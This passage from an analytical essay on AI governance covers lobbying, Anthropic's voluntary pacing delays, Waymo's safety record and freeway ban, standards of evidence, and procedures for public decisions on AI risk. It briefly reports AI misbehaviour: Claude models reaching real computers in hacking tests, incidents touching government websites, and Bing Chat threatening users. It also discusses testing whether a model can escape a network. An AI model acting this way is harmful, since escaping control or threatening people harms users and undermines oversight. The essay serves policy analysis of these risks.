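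Changing a date is a small amendment by Lindblom's measure, because it leaves every duty in the law. For a person rejected for a job by faulty software in 2027, the effect is the same as having no such duties. The late standards were a real problem for businesses, which had no instructions to follow. But the postponement also gives companies sixteen more months to ask for further changes, while the applicants who would have benefited do not yet know that the delay will affect them.

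On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. OpenAI also made disclosures, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography.

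According to The New York Times, the NSA also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies kept their research programmes and announced no pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings, which gave the agency some secrecy, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

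Neither party to this bargain represents everyone who relies on encryption. The NSA protects American communications but also tries to read foreign ones, so it has a reason to want few people to know about some weaknesses. The companies want to continue their work. A bank in Brazil, which mainly wants to know how soon to replace its systems, had no part in the talks.

### What each side can offer or withhold

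Companies that disagree about regulation have been spending against one another. Federal disclosures show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman, raised $125 million that year to support candidates who favour light national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger rules. Brockman has since endorsed Altman's call for shared limits, so even one person's political spending and public position can conflict.

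Firms also control most of the technical information. At the White House meeting in late September, Amodei did not mention safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published an account the next evening. One official told Curi that Anthropic had been "hiding the ball". Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. Either way, the government had negotiated a safety accord without knowing about incidents on its own websites that Anthropic, a signatory, knew about.

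Governments depend on AI investment as well. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of American output in the first half of 2025 but 92 per cent of its growth. He added that there would have been some other growth without it. Anthropic has since gone public after setting out how it could reach a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI has sought new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A sharp fall in the value of such companies would hurt savers and the administration in office.

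The companies depend in turn on a few thousand specialists whom their rivals would hire. Amodei writes that when a responsible practice leads recruits to choose Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This dependence gives the July letter, which has 1,386 names, more weight than most petitions of that size.

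The public's main resource is its votes. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Curi cites a poll from October 2026 in which a majority thought AI was bad for society. Senator Chris Murphy urged fellow Democrats to make the industry's political money an issue, and the party won control of Congress in November. Nobody has shown that AI decided many votes, and people who want slower development may still choose a candidate for other reasons. Public opinion has more clearly affected what politicians propose. A year and a half after the House voted to block state AI rules, none of the three leading bills would override a stronger state law.

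### Whether business got its way

Much of this fits Lindblom's view that business holds a privileged position. By December 2026 the companies faced no new federal law, the White House had chosen to let them police themselves, and European firms had been given more time. The government negotiated directly with chief executives, who could tell it what their companies would accept.

Yet several of those executives had spent eleven weeks asking for binding rules without getting them. If governments simply did what leading firms wanted, Congress would have passed something like Amodei's plan. Replying that other businesses wanted no law and won would not help the theory, because firms were on both sides. Any outcome would then count as a victory for business, and the theory would not explain which side prevails.

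Preemption is a better test, because much of the industry wanted it and Congress had several chances to grant it. So far the industry has lost. Disagreement among AI companies probably helped the opponents of preemption, since a senator could vote against the ten-year ban and point out that a leading AI company opposed it too. The companies' wealth also seems to have made them unattractive allies. Curi found that lawmakers of both parties and some White House advisers treated AI executives as a political liability.

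The leading developers agree that private companies should go on building more capable AI. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and the September accord was based on the assumption that development would continue. Whether companies should go on building is a grand issue in Lindblom's sense, the kind he expected hardly anyone to raise. He was wrong in this case, since Sanders has proposed a ban and, according to VandeHei and Allen, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new frontier models. But neither chamber of Congress has voted on a ban, so the companies remain free to build.

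### A six-week delay worth two or three days

Amodei partly took up Sacks's dare to slow down voluntarily. His November essay announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors did not punish the company for slowing down by this much, though one morning's prices prove little.

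They may have judged the steps too small to matter. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate delays to superintelligence, so its figures do not independently confirm the group's estimates.

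| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

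The delay to pretraining achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues. A waiting period has more effect because it applies again to each generation of models, though researchers can meanwhile use the previous model. Suppose that they work at a fraction *f* of full speed with the older model. A wait of *w* days then costs *w*(1 − *f*) days of progress, and over *n* generations the total is

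*nw*(1 − *f*)

If researchers use an older model that is 80 per cent as useful during each wait, then over six generations a 14-day wait delays research by about 17 days and a 60-day wait by 72. If the older model is only half as useful, the delays are 42 and 180 days. The same rule therefore slows research most when each new model is a large improvement, which is also when people have the most to check.

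Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop. Amodei argued in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which gives a less hostile standard for judging the offer. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, even the 60-day wait that Amodei wants required by law would add about a third of a year.

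Whether a step is too small depends on its purpose. The delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous AI by a negligible two or three days, an effect nobody could detect afterwards. It would still be worth six weeks of security work before the next model exists, if Anthropic uses the time well. The 14-day wait may also teach the company how to run a longer one, including how to decide which models to cover and how to stop researchers from using them early. Lifland values the wait partly as practice. That practice is most useful if Anthropic states in advance which results would make it lengthen the wait.

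A small first step also has to leave time for later ones. Lindblom's official can begin modestly because the problem will still be there next year. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project doubt this holds for AI. They think making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so they want an immediate pause on AI research followed by negotiations for an international agreement. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small without a pause, in which case a few months may be enough to improve safeguards. But if Lifland is right, small unilateral delays could use up the available time while making governments feel that the companies have already acted.

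### Who is missing from the bargaining

Gaikwad and colleagues observe that people who suffer diffuse harms rarely organise. People may not know that an agency used an algorithm to help cut their benefits, so they cannot find one another and demand a hearing. A 2024 federal memorandum told agencies to notify people about AI decisions and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 removed both requirements but kept the inventories that officials use to track the government's AI systems. North Carolina's state framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but states that it creates no enforceable right. In both cases, officials can learn a good deal about AI while the people affected have little to bargain with.

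Workers who expect AI to replace them are also largely absent from the bargaining. Politicians mention their jobs, but no union signed the White House accord or helped set its December dates. The employees who did make themselves heard work for AI companies, which need their skills.

Most of the world's governments have even less say. All six signatories to the accord are American companies. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the EU had to ask the American government's permission for access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find thousands of unknown software flaws, even though the EU has a large market and its own law. Britain has its testing institute, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep AI under human control, a proposal Hassabis endorsed. China was not part of the September accord, although Amodei notes that the White House has taken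 steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

Kenya has no frontier developer to regulate, and its market is too small to make companies change their plans. Its hospitals run much of the same software as hospitals in Boston and will have the same flaws to repair. If the American government and a few companies decide who learns of those flaws first, Kenyan officials can ask to be included, but they have almost no leverage if they are refused.

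## Which AI decisions tests can settle and which need political agreement

Some AI decisions need far less bargaining than the White House accord did. In November 2026 three driverless taxis entered a closed stretch of a Californian freeway, and six days later the state banned their operator from all its freeways. No test result could settle the pace of AI development like that. Four features of a decision account for most of the difference:

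- How often does the harm occur? Testers can estimate the rate of a frequent harm, but hardly that of one that has never happened.
- How soon do results appear? A finding is of little use if it arrives after the next decision.
- Can people reverse the step? If so, a mistake costs only what happens before they correct it.
- Do people agree on the aim? If not, the same result may please some of them and alarm others.

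| Decision | Frequency of harm | Speed of results | Reversible? | Agreed aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting driverless cars carry passengers | High enough to count | Months | Yes, by restricting a permit | On safety, but not on jobs |
| Releasing a model that might be catastrophically misaligned | No catastrophe so far | Perhaps too late | Perhaps not | On avoiding catastrophe, but not on what to give up for it |
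| Setting the pace of AI development | Differs from harm to harm | Years | A pause is, but the spread of a capability hardly is | No |
| Sharing the gains from AI | Continuous | Years | Partly, since taxes can change | No |

### Driverless cars

By the end of June 2026 Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Three crashes killed or seriously injured someone, 95 per cent fewer than the expected 58. With so few of these crashes, the underlying reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent.

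*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the company. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and finds that Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The researchers had to remove duplicate records and decide which scrapes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other companies had not disclosed their mileage. The institute concluded that the federal data are too poor to monitor a large expansion continuously. California now requires mileage data under rules described in the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

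Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where the company has offered public rides only since November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV restricted the company's permit on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo responded that there were no injuries or collisions near the Route 101 site, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). To return to the state's freeways, the company must prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. The California halt was its second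 in the state in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The ban is compatible with the crash figures because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still endanger a road crew. The DMV chose to act before a car hit someone. Acting early carried little risk, since a freeway restriction mostly makes passengers' trips longer and the DMV can lift it. California has taken stronger steps before. Waymo's rival Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a California Assembly document.

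Even with good data, somebody has to choose the standard. Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. A passenger might reasonably want a robotaxi to match a sober and alert driver. A lorry driver who fears for their job can also accept every figure Waymo publishes and still oppose the technology. FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* reports that labour groups repeatedly backed bills to restrict or ban driverless lorries, and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed at least one.

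### Catastrophic misalignment

Nobody can safely cause a catastrophe as an experiment, and a run of harmless AI releases is weak evidence that one will not happen. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty even if each launch carried a 28 per cent risk of disaster. By the same standard, the shuttle fleet's 24 safe flights could not rule out a 12 per cent risk per launch.

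But engineers had evidence beyond the launch record. They had found damaged seals after earlier flights and warned against launching in the cold. Decisions about rare disasters have to draw on near misses like these and on an understanding of how a system might fail. For frontier AI, the near misses include the hacking tests in which Claude reached real computers.

Nearly everyone wants to avoid an AI catastrophe, but people disagree about how likely one is. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that evidence will end this disagreement. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from many similar cases, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither similar events nor a precise model to work from, so their estimates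 often differ by orders of magnitude.

This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the risk. Testing is still useful, because testers can answer narrower questions. For example, if a model cannot escape a poorly secured network, people can worry less about it escaping a well-secured one. METR reasoned in much this way about Anthropic's models.

### The pace of development and the sharing of gains

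Even if testers could measure every risk exactly, people could still disagree about which ones to accept. To speed up medical research, a patient with an incurable cancer might accept a risk that a healthy twenty-year-old would refuse, and neither would have misread the evidence. Forecasters can estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, but forecasts can't settle whether the extra safety is worth the benefits lost in the meantime.

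Some options are also easier to undo than others. A government can end a pause, although its companies may have fallen behind foreign rivals by then. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This difference is a reason for caution to someone who mainly fears misuse, but a much weaker one to someone who mainly fears that another country will get ahead.

Trials can help a little more with sharing the gains from AI. A government could test whether retraining grants or cash payments do more for workers whom AI has replaced, but no trial could show how much the owners of AI companies owe those workers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, acknowledges that better tools for managing risk do little by themselves to distribute benefits fairly or keep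 power in check.

### How much evidence a rule should need

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors argued that a government should have strong evidence of an AI risk before it adopts a highly committal policy. They also asked for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing tools. If a search engine gives a poisoner the same instructions as a chatbot, restricting the chatbot will protect few people.

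Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential but argue that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they detect open insults in a model's output more readily than subtle bias. Much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen authors had company ties that their article did not disclose. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more proof to delay regulation, and a high standard of evidence could help AI companies do the same.

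Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do (as a ban on an ingredient limits a food company), and process rules, which govern how they do it (as nutrition labels do). They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they regard it as a reason to adopt process rules at once, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and the United States only one, a government institute.

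Critics may object that paperwork is a burden and a step toward stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this work. If the documents later lead to stricter rules, it will be because people found their contents persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

Bommasani's group has since moved closer to this position. It now recommends that governments encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose their safety practices to the public, and protect independent researchers from legal threats. Its members have also listed their ties to companies. The two camps still disagree over substantive rules when evidence is thin, and distinguishing these from process rules does not always help. A compulsory outside assessment is formally a process rule, but it has the same effect as a six-month ban if qualified assessors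 have a waiting list that long.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma", because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, makes no policy recommendations, including on whether to act early or wait.

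Whether a regulator should wait for more evidence depends partly on how the harm grows, as Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) explain in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. Suppose a fault in a popular AI agent has damaged 100 computer networks and the number doubles every week. If the regulator waits eight weeks for a complete study, the number will reach 25,600. An extra safeguard that costs £1 million a week would have cost £8 million over the same period. Because the harm grows exponentially while the cost of the safeguard rises by a fixed amount each week, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen would let a regulator act on interim results. Their argument is much weaker for a harm that does not spread, and applying it requires someone to judge, before the evidence is in, whether the harm will spread.

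Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm when something goes wrong. They recommend several kinds of measure:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building technical expertise in government and requiring transparency from developers of high-stakes systems
- setting up early-warning systems, protecting whistleblowers and helping defenders of computer networks to use AI
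- promoting competition and open models, so that no single company or regulator controls everything

Narayanan and Kapoor expect everything they recommend, except competition and open models, to help however AI develops. People who disagree about catastrophe can therefore still support those measures, as with Lindblom's tax cut. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course.

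Kapoor and Narayanan oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such policies fail badly if someone steals a model and limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The journalist Derek Thompson disagreed, arguing that AI develops dangerous abilities that surprise even its makers and that governments need the power to keep dangerous products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They wrote that restrictions gain a few months at most, since open models trail the best ones by only months, and that governments should be spending money on securing hospitals and power grids and on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

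The argument from freedom can also support restricting releases, because a government that permits a dangerous release imposes its risk on people who reasonably reject it. Delaying a release by a few months is valuable if hospitals use the time to repair their software. Resilience suits harms that a society can survive and learn from, such as most cyberattacks, but it is a poor answer to a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to respond. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience needs many public bodies to work together, which the American government does badly.

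### If-then commitments and acceptable risk

An if-then commitment specifies a test result and the safeguard that must follow it. It lets people postpone part of their disagreement. Someone who doubts that a model will ever help a novice make a biological weapon can still agree today on what a company should do if a model does.

Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several companies released models that year with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company that adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger will add them far more often than one that waits until a test demonstrates the danger. Testers can report how strong the evidence is, but whoever writes the rule for adding safeguards has to decide whether it is worse to add them unnecessarily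 or to release a dangerous model without them.

A numerical threshold contains a similar judgement. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and would prevent a disaster whose cost is *L*. If the chance of the disaster without the safeguard is *p*, then on a simple comparison of expected costs the safeguard is worth having when *pL* > *C*, so the threshold is

*p* > *C*/*L*

Someone who thinks a disaster would cost $100 billion will consider a $100 million safeguard against it worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 1,000. Someone who puts the loss at $10 trillion, perhaps because of its effects on future generations, will set the threshold at 1 in 100,000. If testers then convince both that the chance is 1 in 10,000, the second will demand the safeguard and the first will call it a waste.

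California's rules for driverless cars show how a law can divide these tasks. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to carry the public. Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, numbers the DMV chose after public consultation. Companies do the driving, report collisions and write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and the way they operate it are safe. The DMV grants permits and may limit a fleet's size, speed or location "when necessary for public safety". It also decides when to lift a limit, so Waymo cannot lift the freeway ban itself.

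Completing the required 50,000 miles without an injury crash is weak evidence that a car is safe. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers average 0.19 injury crashes over that distance. A car as safe as a human driver would therefore finish a phase without one about 83 per cent of the time, and a car five times as dangerous would do so about 39 per cent of the time. A company would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its car was no worse than a human driver. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the safety case, and officials have to judge whether it is convincing.

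The rule for restricting a fleet sets no numerical threshold. Kolt and colleagues see advantages in such open-ended standards, because nobody can list every future danger. A rule that required a certain number of injuries before a restriction would have kept Waymo on the freeways. But officials with this much discretion may yield to pressure from a company or its opponents.

Under its own framework, a company does most of these tasks itself. It typically chooses the threshold, runs many of the tests, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and can rewrite the framework. When METR suggested that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, no public official was responsible for deciding whether they had.

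### Joining tests to a public decision

If testers should measure a risk and the public should decide how much of it to accept, a government needs a procedure that connects the two tasks. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, proposes one with three "spaces". In the first, participants agree on rules and procedures. In the second, they argue about what an AI system would mean for society, and in the third, they reach a decision for which someone is accountable. Fourie also wants them to discuss what opportunities a system would create, since he thinks the EU's AI Act gives officials no good way to weigh benefits against risks. The proposal adds a point, missing from Popper, at which reasonable people stop arguing and someone answers for the result, though it will matter a great deal who that is.

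A more familiar device is the citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot to resemble the population. They hear experts and advocates, deliberate and then vote. An assembly on AI could choose an acceptable level of risk, and an institute could then judge whether a model exceeds it. Experience in other fields suggests that an assembly's effect depends on what politicians do with its advice. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended wider access to abortion, and in a referendum the next year 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but parliament adopted a weaker law in 2021. Neither case is a controlled test. Irish opinion, for example, had been shifting for years before the assembly met.

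A trigger written into law gives a public decision more force. Legislators would set the threshold, perhaps on an assembly's advice, and state which safeguard applies once it is crossed. They would also name an independent tester. They could let a minister waive the safeguard, but only if the minister publishes the reasons. The bills before Congress would create some of the necessary powers.

Passing such a law does not ensure that anyone carries it out. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of 45 federal AI requirements, in which researchers could verify from public records that agencies had implemented fewer than 40 per cent. As a hypothesis for future research, they also warn of "legitimacy before protection", the risk that inventories and published plans win people's trust before anyone affected by an AI decision has a binding way to challenge it. An assembly whose advice nobody has to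 follow could also win trust before people have that protection.

Legislators can take their time agreeing on what should trigger a restriction, then let officials act quickly when it happens. California's DMV took a year to adopt the draft rules it published in April 2025, which partly supports the many AI researchers who think politics is too slow for these decisions. But it restricted Waymo within six days of the Route 101 incident, because it already had the power to do so. Six days would still be too long for a fault that spreads between computers in hours, so for such faults the law would have to authorise an automatic shutdown or let the tester order one.

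Companies can capture a political process, as *Politics and Markets* would lead one to expect, but giving the decisions to experts would not remove the companies' influence. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that a large majority of computer science academics have at some time worked for big technology firms or taken their money. Experts also lack a mandate to decide how much risk other people should bear, and they may not think to measure what matters to those people. Western research on fairness, for instance, has concentrated on race and gender and paid less attention to caste, which matters greatly in India.

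A better protection against capture is to let outsiders see the events that set off the trigger. A passing driver filmed the Waymo that tried to overtake the highway patrol, and the video spread widely before the DMV announced its ban. The public can't see a model misbehaving inside a company's own network, so a trigger for frontier AI would depend on incident reports, whistleblowers and inspectors whom the company cannot turn away.
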